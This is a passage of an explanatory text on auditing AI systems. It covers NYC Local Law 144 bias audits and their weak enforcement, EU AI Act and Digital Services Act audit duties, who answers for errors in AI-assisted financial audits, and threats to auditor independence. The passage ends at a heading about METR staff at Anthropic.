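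Some systems need assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has designated for this work. Providers of biometric systems can usually avoid this if they have fully applied officially recognised standards. For AI in products such as medical devices, existing product rules determine whether a notified body takes part. The notified body's certificate lasts up to four years for the listed uses and up to five for AI in regulated products, unless a substantial change requires a new assessment.

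Even a certificate from an outside body cannot show whether a customer's staff oversee the system properly, because the assessment normally takes place before they use it. An auditor of the hiring company could accept the certificate as evidence about the tool's design, but would still have to test the company's own oversight arrangements.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year after the European Commission has designated them. Many of the Act's duties concern AI, because platforms use it to recommend posts and remove illegal content. The auditor seeks reasonable assurance and reaches a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the conclusion is anything other than "positive", the auditor makes recommendations, and the platform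 has a month to report what it has done about them or justify doing something else. The platform must also publish the audit report.

These audits combine very different tests. The largest platforms must offer at least one version of their recommendations that is not based on profiling the user. An auditor can switch to that version on accounts with different histories and check whether the feeds still differ. These platforms must also take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against risks to elections or children. Two auditors could study the same measures and disagree about whether they were effective, so a positive conclusion on that duty depends far more on judgement.

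### Which AI Act duties apply now

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and public benefits. In May 2026 the European Parliament and EU governments agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. They also agreed to postpone the duties for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. The postponement covers the duties on human oversight and conformity assessment.

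Other parts of the Act already apply. Its bans on certain practices, including most uses of AI to infer employees' emotions at work, took effect in February 2025. Duties for providers of general-purpose models followed in August 2025, and the duty to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot took effect in August 2026.

An auditor who examines a hiring tool in December 2026 should therefore not report a breach of the Act's oversight rules, but can report that the company is not ready for them. Some older duties already apply. EU data protection law restricts significant decisions that a machine makes alone, and in many of the cases where it permits them, people have a right to human intervention.

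### Which tools New York City's law covers

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring tools. Its Local Law 144 forbids employers and employment agencies from using an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. Enforcement began in July 2023.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and explains it in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The law covers tools that use machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to help make employment decisions, and that substantially assist or replace a person's discretion. Screening counts as an employment decision, so the law can apply even when people make the final choice. Searching a CV database for people to invite to apply does not count, because those people have not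 yet applied.

The phrase "substantially assists" causes most of the difficulty. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists three ways a tool can meet this test: the employer relies only on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion supported by people or other factors.

Suppose two employers rent the same tool. One weights the tool's score at 40% and an interview and a test at 30% each. The other weights the score at 30% and the interview and test at 35% each. The law covers only the first employer's use, although the model and any bias in it are identical. An auditor therefore has to examine how recruiters use the score in practice. If the second employer's recruiters never interview anyone in the bottom half of the ranking, they rely on the score alone at that stage, whatever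 weights the policy sets.

Adding a human reviewer can also exempt a tool from the law. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, many systems that keep a person involved would not fit the law's definition. This is a weak reason for an exemption, because people in experiments often accepted an AI's wrong advice. A recruiter who accepts nearly every recommendation has little effect on the tool's bias, but the employer can argue that the recruiter's judgement carried more weight than the tool.

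### The required calculation

The auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The combinations can reveal disparities that don't appear in the separate figures. Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 white men, 60 of 100 white women, 60 of 100 Black men and 40 of 100 Black women. Men and women both have a selection rate of 50%, as do Black and white applicants, so the impact ratios by sex and by race are all 1. But the ratio for Black women compared with Black men is 0.67.

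Some tools score people instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the sample's median. This measure may have little to do with how an employer uses the scores. If a tool scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and half of each group is above the median, the ratio of women's share to men's is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 200, and 150 of them are men, the selection rates are 15% for men and 5% for women, and the ratio is 0.33.

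The auditor normally uses data from real applications. Several employers may pool their data, even if they used the tool for different types of jobs. An employer that contributed a few hundred records to a pool of 100,000 can rely on the result even if the tool worked very differently for its own applicants. If there is too little real data, the auditor may use test data. DCWP's only requirement for test data is an explanation in the published summary. The auditor may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

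The city sets no minimum impact ratio. In its final rule, DCWP (2023) described the calculation as consistent with the federal selection guidelines, but the city did not adopt their four-fifths threshold. An employer with an impact ratio of 0.3 complies with this part of the law if it commissions the audit and publishes the result. Other laws against discrimination still apply, and DCWP refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights. The calculation is in the city's own rules, so the federal vote to withdraw the guidelines does not remove it.

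### Publication and penalties

Employers must publish a summary of the latest audit in the employment section of their website or link to one there. The summary must include the date of the audit, the source of the data, each group's numbers and ratios, and how many people the auditor could not assign to a group. Employers must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Employers are responsible for these duties even if a vendor built the tool and arranged the audit.

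The law's text, as published on intro.nyc, sets a penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation. The Rules of the City of New York set the exact amounts at $375 for the first violation, $1,350 for the second and $1,500 for each one after that. If the city treated each day as the next violation, the penalties for 30 days of use without an audit would total $43,725 ($375 + $1,350 + 28 × $1,500).

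### Why a missing audit does not prove a violation

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for evidence of compliance, beginning a few months after enforcement started. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3%).

The students could not conclude that 95% of the employers broke the law, because they could not see which employers used a covered tool. An employer might have no such tool, or might have decided, rightly or wrongly, that its tool was outside the definition. Some may have sent their notices by email or posted the audit where the students did not find it. Others may have been unaware of the law, still looking for an auditor, or keeping a bad result private. The researchers call this situation, in which an outsider can confirm compliance but not a violation, "null compliance".

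The table shows how much the results depend on the number of covered employers, which is unknown. It assumes that every employer that complied posted an audit the students could find.

| Share of the 391 using a covered tool | Employers covered | Covered employers that complied | Violations among the 373 without an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 18 (90%) | 2 |
| 20% | 78 | 18 (23%) | 60 |
| 40% | 156 | 18 (12%) | 138 |

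The 18 audits could reflect either nearly full compliance or widespread evasion. Surveys suggest that AI is common in hiring, which makes nearly full compliance less plausible, but they do not show how many employers give its output enough weight for the law to apply. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers avoided the tools altogether because of the law. Their missing audits are a sign that the law changed their behaviour.

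An auditor inside the company can determine whether the law covers a tool by listing the software that recruiters use, comparing its scores with their decisions, and checking whether anyone recorded a reason for treating a tool as exempt. If the tool is covered and nobody has audited it in the past year, the missing audit proves a violation.

Employers with bad results also have a reason not to publish them. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum penalty for ignoring the law at $547,500 a year and points out that a discrimination case can cost much more. Publishing a low impact ratio could provide evidence for such a case.

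### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, examined all the bias audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of those companies use software to manage job applications, according to an industry report. For the reasons above, the gap between those figures does not measure how many companies broke the law.

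Finding the audits took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection. Some employers or auditors overwrote old audits by posting new ones at the same web address. One report disappeared before the researchers had finished checking their data, so they had to leave it out. An applicant who wanted to know whether a tool had become fairer over two years might have no earlier audit to compare with the new one.

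Gerchick and colleagues note that 96% of the 386 impact ratios in the reports collected for *Null Compliance* were above 0.8. These ratios cannot be assumed to be typical of hiring tools in the city, because they come from employers that chose to publish, and employers with worse results may have kept them private.

Missing data can also make a result look better than it is. Suppose an employer knows the sex of 800 applicants, and its tool selected 200 of 400 men and 180 of 400 women. The ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 45% ÷ 50% = 0.9. Another 200 applicants did not state their sex. If the tool selected 60 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women in this group, the true rates are 52% for men and 40% for women, and the ratio falls to 0.77. Gerchick and colleagues found that, after accounting for missing data, many of the audited tools could be below the four-fifths threshold.

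DCWP does not let auditors fill in missing data by inferring people's sex or race, for example from their names. This prevents some errors, but auditors then report the number of applicants whose sex or race is unknown without knowing how those applicants would change the ratio. An auditor could still calculate the best and worst possible ratios and publish them beside the required one, because DCWP treats its requirements as a minimum.

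### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit that found DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 ineffective. DCWP had reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results.

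The 17 potential violations are unproven, and they cannot support an estimate for all employers. The list of 32 companies included only those whose audits researchers had already found, so the review left out any employer that had published nothing. The comparison is better evidence about the reviewers, because two public bodies applied the same law to the same companies and got very different results. The Comptroller attributed the difference partly to DCWP's failure to use its own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office.

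DCWP relied mainly on complaints and received only two about hiring tools in the period, according to Hoodline (2026). The low number is weak evidence of compliance, because applicants may not know that a tool rejected them, and those who do may not manage to reach DCWP. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% never reached DCWP, and an operator told one caller to complain to the employer.

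*Null Compliance* had described the law as giving DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller found instead that DCWP could look for violations without waiting for a complaint but rarely did. The agency said it lacked the means. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025), its commissioner at the time, told the City Council in June 2025 that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law.

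DCWP told the Comptroller it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised better handling of complaints, stronger reviews of bias audits and more technical help. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. So DCWP is still unlikely to notice an employer that publishes nothing unless someone complains or the agency changes its position.

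Since then the agency has gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and more money. *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (Levine, 2026) reported 409 staff in May and authority to employ 561, the most in the agency's history. It listed cases about delivery workers' pay, work schedules and hidden fees, but did not mention Local Law 144. In the autumn, Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

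WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decisions among the commissioner's early priorities and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The commissioner's focus makes enforcement more likely, but does not show that DCWP now reviews bias audits more thoroughly. A City Council bill from May would create an office to receive complaints about AI and recommend enforcement, as Hoodline reports. New York City Council's *Local Laws of the City of New York for the Year 2026* (2026) includes a law requiring a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees, including in hiring.

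### Compliance and responsible use

Local Law 144 requires a calculation, a publication and a notice from companies that use hiring software. A company can provide all three for a tool that strongly favours men. The law does not require companies to prove that their software "isn't sexist or racist", though Gerchick and colleagues recall that some news outlets reported this when it took effect.

Other places have set different criteria for similar tools. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes an Illinois law, in force since January 2026, that forbids employers to use AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect but does not require a bias audit. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, relies mainly on notices but also lets courts consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination claims. An employer that uses a tool with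 an impact ratio of 0.6 could comply with New York's audit law and still face a discrimination claim in Illinois over the same tool.

A good impact ratio would not make the tool suitable either. Local Law 144 does not require an audit to test whether a tool predicts job performance. Its bias audits cover only sex, race and ethnicity, so a tool could reject most applicants with a disability or everyone over 50 and still pass, although other laws forbid such discrimination.

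An employer can pass a compliance audit and still misuse a hiring tool. Suppose a vendor designs a test of reaction speed for warehouse workers, and a hospital uses it to choose nurses. The bias audit is recent, the summary is on the hospital's website and every applicant receives a notice. A compliance auditor can find nothing wrong under Local Law 144, even though the hospital rejects good nurses because of a test that has little to do with nursing.

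An employer with good evidence that its tool predicts performance and treats groups fairly can still violate the law. If it sends its notices eight business days in advance instead of the required ten, the auditor has to report the violation, even though it may have done little harm.

One argument for keeping compliance audits this narrow is that employers can find out in advance what the law requires, and auditors do not replace those requirements with their own idea of a good hiring process.

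But an auditor who notices the hospital's mistake should speak up. The auditor can give a clean conclusion on Local Law 144, state that this conclusion does not cover whether the test suits the job, and report the concern separately to the hospital's board. The board can then ask the vendor for evidence that reaction speed predicts good nursing, and stop using the test if the vendor has none.

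## Who answers for an audit that used AI

Auditors have to answer for their own failures as well as report other people's. Suppose an audit firm's AI tool scans a retailer's 5,000 contracts and misses a lease, so the audited accounts leave out a £30 million debt. The vendor had updated the tool's model two weeks earlier, and the firm's central technology team had not tested the new version. A junior auditor had ten minutes to check the tool's list of leases, and the partner in charge then signed a clean opinion.

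### Four kinds of responsibility

Asking who is responsible for the missing debt could mean any of four things.

| Kind | Question | Likely answer here |
|---|---|---|
| Causing the error | Whose acts or omissions contributed to it? | The retailer, the vendor, the central team, the junior auditor and the partner |
| Being to blame | Who did worse than they could and should have? | The central team, and whoever allowed only ten minutes for the check |
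| Being liable | Who must pay or accept another penalty? | The firm, and perhaps the partner |
| Having to explain | Who must account for what was done and why? | The partner and the firm |

The junior auditor helped cause the error but may not be to blame, because nobody could search 5,000 contracts in ten minutes. The firm may have to pay for the central team's mistake even if its leaders did nothing wrong. The partner would have to explain the audit even if every decision in it had been reasonable.

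Auditors are usually not liable for an error alone. They offer reasonable assurance rather than certainty, so courts generally ask whether they were negligent. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act lets the audit regulator, the PCAOB, suspend or bar auditors only for intentional, knowing or reckless conduct, or for repeated negligence.

### What the standards require of partners and firms

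Regulators hold the firm and the engagement partner, who leads the work, fully responsible for the audit whether or not they used AI. When the UK's FRC published its AI guidance in March 2026, its head of regulatory standards, Mark Babington, said "the firms and responsible individuals" were accountable for audit quality, according to the magazine Board Agenda. Responsible individuals are the people licensed to sign audit reports in the UK.

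The standards that make the engagement partner responsible for an audit mostly predate generative AI. Under *International Standard on Auditing 220*, the partner takes overall responsibility for the audit's quality. The partner may assign work to others but remains responsible for directing, supervising and reviewing it. The partner need not read every audit document, but must review those on significant matters and judgements. The US counterpart, the PCAOB's *AS 1201*, likewise makes the partner responsible for the engagement and for supervising the team.

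*ISA 220* defines the audit team as people and treats software as a "technological resource", so the rules on supervising team members do not apply directly to AI agents. This is awkward because the agents in KPMG's pilot did work that junior auditors usually do. The partner has to decide whether the tool is suitable and supervise the people who use it. If a contract is missing from a list, the partner can learn something by asking the junior who compiled it, but a model's explanation of its own output is weak evidence.

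*International Standard on Quality Management 1* (ISQM 1) requires the firm as a whole to have appropriate technology, including any tools it buys, and to assign ultimate responsibility for its quality system to its chief executive or managing partner. The untested update in the lease example is therefore a problem with one audit and possibly also a failure of the firm's quality system. The PCAOB's counterpart, QC 1000, takes effect on 15 December 2026.

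The international ethics code for accountants has had provisions on technology since December 2024. An accountant who intends to use a tool's output must determine whether it is appropriate for the purpose. Relevant factors include how heavily the accountant will rely on the output, whether anyone has tested the tool, and whether the accountant, or an expert they can consult, can understand and explain it. A partner can meet this standard without knowing how a language model works internally, but the fact that the firm supplied the tool is a weak reason for relying on it.

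### What the audit file has to show

A partner can explain an audit only if the team recorded what it did. Under both the international and the US standards, an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit must be able to understand from the file what the team did, what it found and how it reached its conclusions. *AS 1215*, the PCAOB's documentation standard, also requires the file to show who did the work, who reviewed it and when. If the file does not show that someone did a test, the auditor cannot prove it later by oral explanation alone.

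According to CalCPA, a society of California accountants, the note "AI tool was used" does not meet the equivalent standard for audits of private US companies. For the lease tool, a useful record would include the model version, the date of its last test, and how many contracts the tool read and flagged. It would also describe which contracts a person checked, what errors they found and why the team relied on the tool's results for the rest. The team should also keep the output, because the model might give a different answer if run again.

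CalCPA reports that PCAOB inspectors have already found gaps in firms' records of how they used AI. Some firms used AI to look for unusual journal entries but did not document how they calibrated the tool, what data it used or how they dealt with false alarms. This is a deficiency even if the tool's results were correct, because a firm has a duty to explain its audit.

A PCAOB board member warned that inspectors might demand so much documentation that AI would become more expensive to defend than manual sampling. Firms might then keep using a weaker method because it is easier to explain.

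### Where the US regulator stands

After Demetrios (Jim) Logothetis became its chair in February 2026, the PCAOB held two public consultations, one in March on its strategic priorities and one in June on its standards. Dozens of letters listed AI and the growing stake of private equity in accounting firms as top priorities, according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026).

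The resulting agenda does not include a standard on AI. The PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* lists five projects to change standards, on letters to underwriters, auditor independence, fraud, breaches of law and companies' ability to stay in business. The fraud project may address developments in technology. The agenda also includes a research project on how auditors and companies use new technologies. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects* (2026) reported in May that this was the only project the new leadership kept from the 2025 agenda.

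PCAOB staff also plan guidance on "super intelligence", which in the agenda means AI in general, not a system that surpasses human abilities. President Trump ordered federal agencies in September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The guidance will cover how companies use AI in financial reporting and how auditors use it, but the agenda gives no publication date.

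Until then, firms have to apply general rules. Amendments that took full effect for 2026 audits require auditors to evaluate the reliability of electronic information and investigate items that a technology-assisted analysis identifies, but they do not specifically address AI. CalCPA says most firms believe the existing standards allow them to use AI, but the PCAOB has not confirmed this. Since June, firms have been able to ask PCAOB staff questions, though the PCAOB (2026) describes the answers as informal views.

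Logothetis expects AI to take over part of the audit. In CFO Brew's *The PCAOB should not be “a black box,” chair says* (2026), he called auditing "part science and part art". The science may become automated, he said, but the art "is always going to come down to people". In September he said again that AI could do only part of an auditor's job, and predicted that it would make accounting stronger (Hood, *PCAOB's Logothetis*, 2026).

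The boundary is hard to draw in practice. In the FRC's contract example, the language model makes some accounting judgements, and KPMG's agents reached mostly the same findings as the human team. "Always" is therefore a bold prediction. But even if AI could do all of an auditor's work well, investors might still want a person to answer for it.

### The argument for holding auditors responsible

The case for the regulators' position can be set out in three premises:

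1. Investors rely on the audit opinion, so someone must answer if it is wrong.
2. An AI cannot be sanctioned, because it has no licence to lose and no money to pay.
3. The auditor chose to rely on the AI.

The auditor must therefore answer for the AI's errors.

The first premise is convincing if "answer" means "explain". An investor who lost money because of the missing lease can reasonably expect to learn how the auditors missed it. The premise is less convincing if "answer" means "take the blame", because auditors have always missed some misstatements even after doing everything the standards required, and the audit risk model allows for this.

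The second premise rules out blaming the AI, but not the company that sold it. If the vendor knew that the update made the model worse at finding leases and told nobody, much of the blame belongs to the vendor. The audit firm could sue, although many software contracts limit what a customer can recover. Investors usually have no contract with the vendor, so they have a practical reason to turn to the audit firm first.

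Whether the third premise is true depends on who "the auditor" is. The firm chose the tool, and the partner may have been able to decline it or add other tests. The junior auditor probably had no choice. In the PCAOB speech *Artificial Intelligence and Cryptocurrency* (autumn 2025), a board member suggested that a "human-in-the-lead" might be a better aim than a human in the loop. A person who leads can decide how to use the tool, and the premise is true only of people who have that power.

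The argument therefore supports making the firm liable and making the partner explain. It does not show that either is to blame, and it gives no reason to punish the junior auditor.

### When nobody could have foreseen the error

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias started from the traditional view that people are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough knowledge and control. The makers and operators of a machine that learns may be unable to predict what it will do, so it may be unfair to hold them responsible for some of its errors. Society must then either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

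Suppose the central team had tested the update thoroughly, and the tool missed the lease only because the contract used the term "capacity arrangement", which nobody had thought to test. The vendor, the firm and the partner could all truthfully say they had not foreseen this error.

An audit firm can foresee that an AI tool will make some errors, even if it cannot predict which ones. The FRC's guidance warns that firms cannot eliminate the risk of deficient output. A firm that relied on the tool without any other check would be to blame for taking that risk. A driver who speeds past a school is at fault in the same way, without knowing which child might step into the road.

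If the firm did take reasonable precautions, such as testing a random sample of the contracts that the tool had marked as harmless, a gap in blame remains, because nobody may be at fault. Somebody can still have a duty to explain the error or pay for it. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci make a similar distinction in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), separating gaps in blame from gaps in accountability and in the duty to prevent harm. Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), arguing that the ways people hold each other responsible are flexible enough to cope with new technology.

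### When the nearest person takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish describes the opposite danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot switched off. The pilots, who had little practice in flying by hand at that altitude, lost control. Many accounts focused more on their errors than on how automation had left them unprepared.

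An auditor who reviews AI output could end up in a similar position. The team in the earlier example had 18 seconds to check each flagged payment. If the tool missed a fraud, the file would contain the initials of the person who signed off on that payment, and an investigator looking for someone to blame would quickly find them. Ben Green warns that agencies and vendors can shift blame to the person who checks an algorithm, and audit firms can do the same.

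Partners are less vulnerable than juniors because they have more authority and share in the firm's profits. But a partner whose firm requires every team to use a centrally approved tool may have little more control than a junior. Before blaming either one, an investigator should find out whether that person could have refused the tool, taken more time or ordered another test. A reviewer who had an hour to check ten contracts and signed without opening them is not in a crumple zone, because they had time to look at them.

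### Making the firm pay

One reply to both Matthias and Elish is to place liability on the firm rather than the reviewer. The firm selects and tests the tool, decides how much time reviewers get, keeps the savings and can buy insurance. If the law made the firm pay for certain errors even when nobody was to blame, investors would be compensated and the firm would have a reason to give reviewers enough time. Existing law already partly protects individuals in this way. Under the UK's Companies Act 2006, for example, partners who sign an audit report in the firm's name take on no extra civil liability by doing so.

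Logothetis argued in *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference* that systems, not isolated engagements, produce audit quality, which gives some support to a focus on firms. One example in the speech was the audit of Adelphia, a US cable company, in the early 2000s. According to the charges, the audit firm correctly identified the engagement as risky and assigned a special review partner, but that partner was not an effective control. Punishing the partner alone would not have fixed the review process.

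The speech also cites critics of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, who said that responsibility in the firm had become so spread out that the right accounting answer did not always prevail, even when people knew it. If only "the firm" answers for an AI tool, each person may assume that someone else is watching it. This is a good reason to keep a named partner who has to explain the audit, alongside a firm that has to pay.

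Firms may also be unable to pay if one tool's failure affects many audits at once. Suppose a firm does 400 audits a year, each with a 1% chance of a failure that costs £20 million. If the failures are independent, the firm can expect about four a year, costing £80 million, and the chance of more than ten is below 1 in 300. If every audit instead relies on one tool with a 1% chance of a fault that spoils them all, the average is still four failures a year, but all 400 audits would fail together in about one year in 100, at a cost of £8 billion. Few insurers would cover that, so regulators would also need to ask how many audits depend on the same model.

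### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In October 2025, Deloitte Australia agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a government report that contained invented material, the Associated Press reported. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had commissioned the report to review a computer system that automates penalties for jobseekers. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, found that the report cited academic work that did not exist. It also contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment.

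The four kinds of responsibility still apply in this case, but it was not a financial audit, so it doesn't show what an audit regulator would do. The cause of the errors is not fully established. Deloitte disclosed in a corrected version that it had used a language model, but did not answer when the Associated Press asked whether AI had produced the errors.

By 2025 it was well known that language models invent references, and anyone can check in a few minutes whether a paper exists. Matthias's responsibility gap is therefore no excuse for the false references, whichever tool or person wrote them. The public cannot fairly blame a junior employee, because it does not know whether anyone told that employee to check the references or whether the employee had time to do so.

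Deloitte, as a firm, bore the financial cost by giving up the final instalment of its fee. It did so under an agreement with its client, not because a court found it liable. Deloitte had not mentioned the language model in the original report, so readers had no warning to look for this type of error. The department said the corrections did not change the report's substance or recommendations.

### The FDA's warning to Purolea

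The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has taken a position much like the audit regulators'. Its warning letter *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), dated 2 April, went to a Michigan company that makes homeopathic drugs. Purolea had told inspectors that it used AI agents to write drug specifications, procedures and production records meant to meet FDA requirements. The company apparently used these documents without further review, according to *Use of AI Agents leads to the first FDA Warning Letter*.

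The letter was the FDA's fourth to mention AI, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026). Manufacturing Chemist's *FDA issues first cGMP warning letter citing AI misuse in pharmaceutical manufacturing* describes it as probably the first to name AI misuse as a violation of drug manufacturing rules.

This case did not involve an audit of accounts either. The FDA objected to the firm's use of AI without review, but it also found insanitary conditions, which a document-writing tool could not have caused by itself. A lawyer quoted in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) said the letter did not mean the agency opposed the technology.

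Purolea's case fits the three-premise argument better than most audits would. The company chose to use the AI agents, had a legal duty to check what they wrote, and could have done so before making any drugs. The FDA addressed its letter to the company's owner and president, who had the authority to require that check. Purolea has since stopped producing drugs.

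## Auditor independence and who checks the auditors

Courts and regulators can hold an audit firm responsible for a bad audit, but usually only after readers have relied on it. Independence rules are meant to help prevent bad audits by removing one cause, the auditor's incentive to please the organisation it is examining.

### Independence of mind and in appearance

Auditors have independence of mind if no outside interest affects their judgement. Readers can judge only whether auditors are independent in appearance, which means that an informed outsider would have no good reason to suspect that such an interest affects their judgement.

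The Ethical Standard of the UK's FRC requires a firm to consider what an "objective, reasonable and informed third party" would conclude about its independence, rather than rely on its own confidence. The FRC's *The objective, reasonable and informed third party test* (2024) describes this person as someone who understands the roles of auditors and managers but is not an auditor, such as an informed investor, so a partner cannot settle the question by asking another partner.

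### Four threats when auditors share what AI finds

The FRC's *Ethical Guidance* page lists *Ethics and Technology*, published on 16 November 2026. It covers auditors who share insights from technology with a company's managers or board, and auditors who let those people use the technology themselves. Auditors had asked for help with such cases, according to *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence* (Umesh, 2026). The risk to independence is greater when the work behind the insights is not part of the audit.

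The FRC's guidance sets out four threats to auditor independence: management, self-review, self-interest and familiarity (Wraight, 2026, *FRC sets out independence risks when auditors share AI-derived insights*). All four could arise at a retailer whose auditor uses AI to read every contract and sales record.

A management threat arises when the auditor in effect helps to run the company. Suppose the AI tool finds that 12 of the retailer's 90 shops lose money. Mentioning this once may be harmless, but if the auditor sends a ranking every month and managers close the shops at the bottom, the auditor is choosing which shops to close. The FRC bars auditors from taking part in management decisions and believes no safeguard can adequately address this threat. Accounting Today's *New technology means new ethical dilemmas for accountants* describes a regulator's concern about "scope creep", in which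 a firm gives too much detail over several years and takes on management's role without noticing.

A self-review threat arises when auditors have to judge their own firm's work. Suppose the firm lets the retailer use its lease-finding tool, and the retailer prepares its accounts from the results. If the auditor then checks the accounts with the same tool, the two lists of leases will probably agree, even if both omit a lease that the tool cannot recognise.

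A self-interest threat arises when the auditor could gain from pleasing the client. The threat may be greater if an insight comes from technology the company lacks, because the auditor may seem to be demonstrating the technology as a "basis for winning future work". For example, an auditor might show the finance director an AI sales forecast just before the audit firm bids to install a forecasting system. *UK regulator warns audit firms over independence risks of hyping AI insights* (Hodge, 2026) describes the guidance as a warning against overhyping AI to sell extra services.

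A familiarity threat arises when the auditor becomes too close to management. For example, an auditor who regularly gives a retailer AI-generated advice on delivery routes, staff turnover and advertising could look like one of its managers, though a single tip about routes would hardly matter.

### What auditors may still share

Wraight says the guidance does not ban AI or add new requirements. If an auditing standard requires auditors to tell the board about something, such as a weakness in internal control, doing so does not threaten their independence. Auditors do not have to document a formal assessment of every insight, and insights from work that supports the audit opinion may often need no formal review.

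AI could broaden that last allowance. An auditor who tests 50 contracts by hand learns little about the others, but a tool that reads all 5,000 for leases can also compare suppliers' prices at almost no extra cost. The firm could then call all of this audit work. A practical test is whether the auditor would have run the search if only the audit team would see the results. The auditor would still search for leases under that condition, but not for cheaper delivery routes.

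### When the developer chooses and pays the auditor

The same threats apply when an AI developer hires an auditor to examine its system. An auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient. UK rules stop a firm from auditing a listed company that regularly provides more than 10% of the firm's fee income. AI auditors generally face no such limit, so a small specialist firm could earn half its income from one developer.

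A developer that chooses which audits to publish can mislead readers even if every auditor is honest. Suppose each auditor has a 20% chance of wrongly clearing an unsafe system. If the developer hires three auditors whose errors are independent and publishes only the most favourable report, the chance that the published report clears the system is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. If developers had to register each audit before it began, readers would at least know that two reports were missing.

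Companies also pay their financial auditors, but shareholders normally appoint those auditors, the law gives them access to the books, and the company must publish their report. An AI developer's auditor may have none of these protections.

An experiment with pollution audits in Gujarat, India, suggests that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked greatly affects the accuracy of their reports. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) found that these auditors reported 7% of factories as exceeding the limit for particulates, when 59% did. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and re-measured some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories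 cut their pollution. The experiment cannot show which change mattered most, and the behaviour of an AI model is harder to re-measure than factory emissions.

### When a firm advises on a system and then audits it

Suppose a firm's consultants help a bank choose the training data and approval threshold for an AI lending model. A year later, another team from the same firm audits the model for bias. A finding of bias would embarrass the auditors' colleagues and might lead the bank to sue the firm. If the consultants chose the threshold themselves, they also made a decision that management should have made.

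*Practical Guidance for Auditors in Technology-Related Scenarios* (2023), from the international and Australian ethics boards for accountants (IESBA and APESB), explains that accountants' independence rules bar a firm from assuming management responsibility for an audit client, including through some IT services. A technology company that sells AI audits might not belong to any profession with such a rule.

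A firm that did not consult on building a model would be a better choice to audit it than one that did. Few people understand these models, and the consultants who helped build one know its weak points, but an auditor from another firm can get that knowledge by interviewing them. Assigning the audit to a separate team within the consulting firm helps less than it may seem, because both teams share the firm's reputation and profits.

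### Six METR staff inside Anthropic

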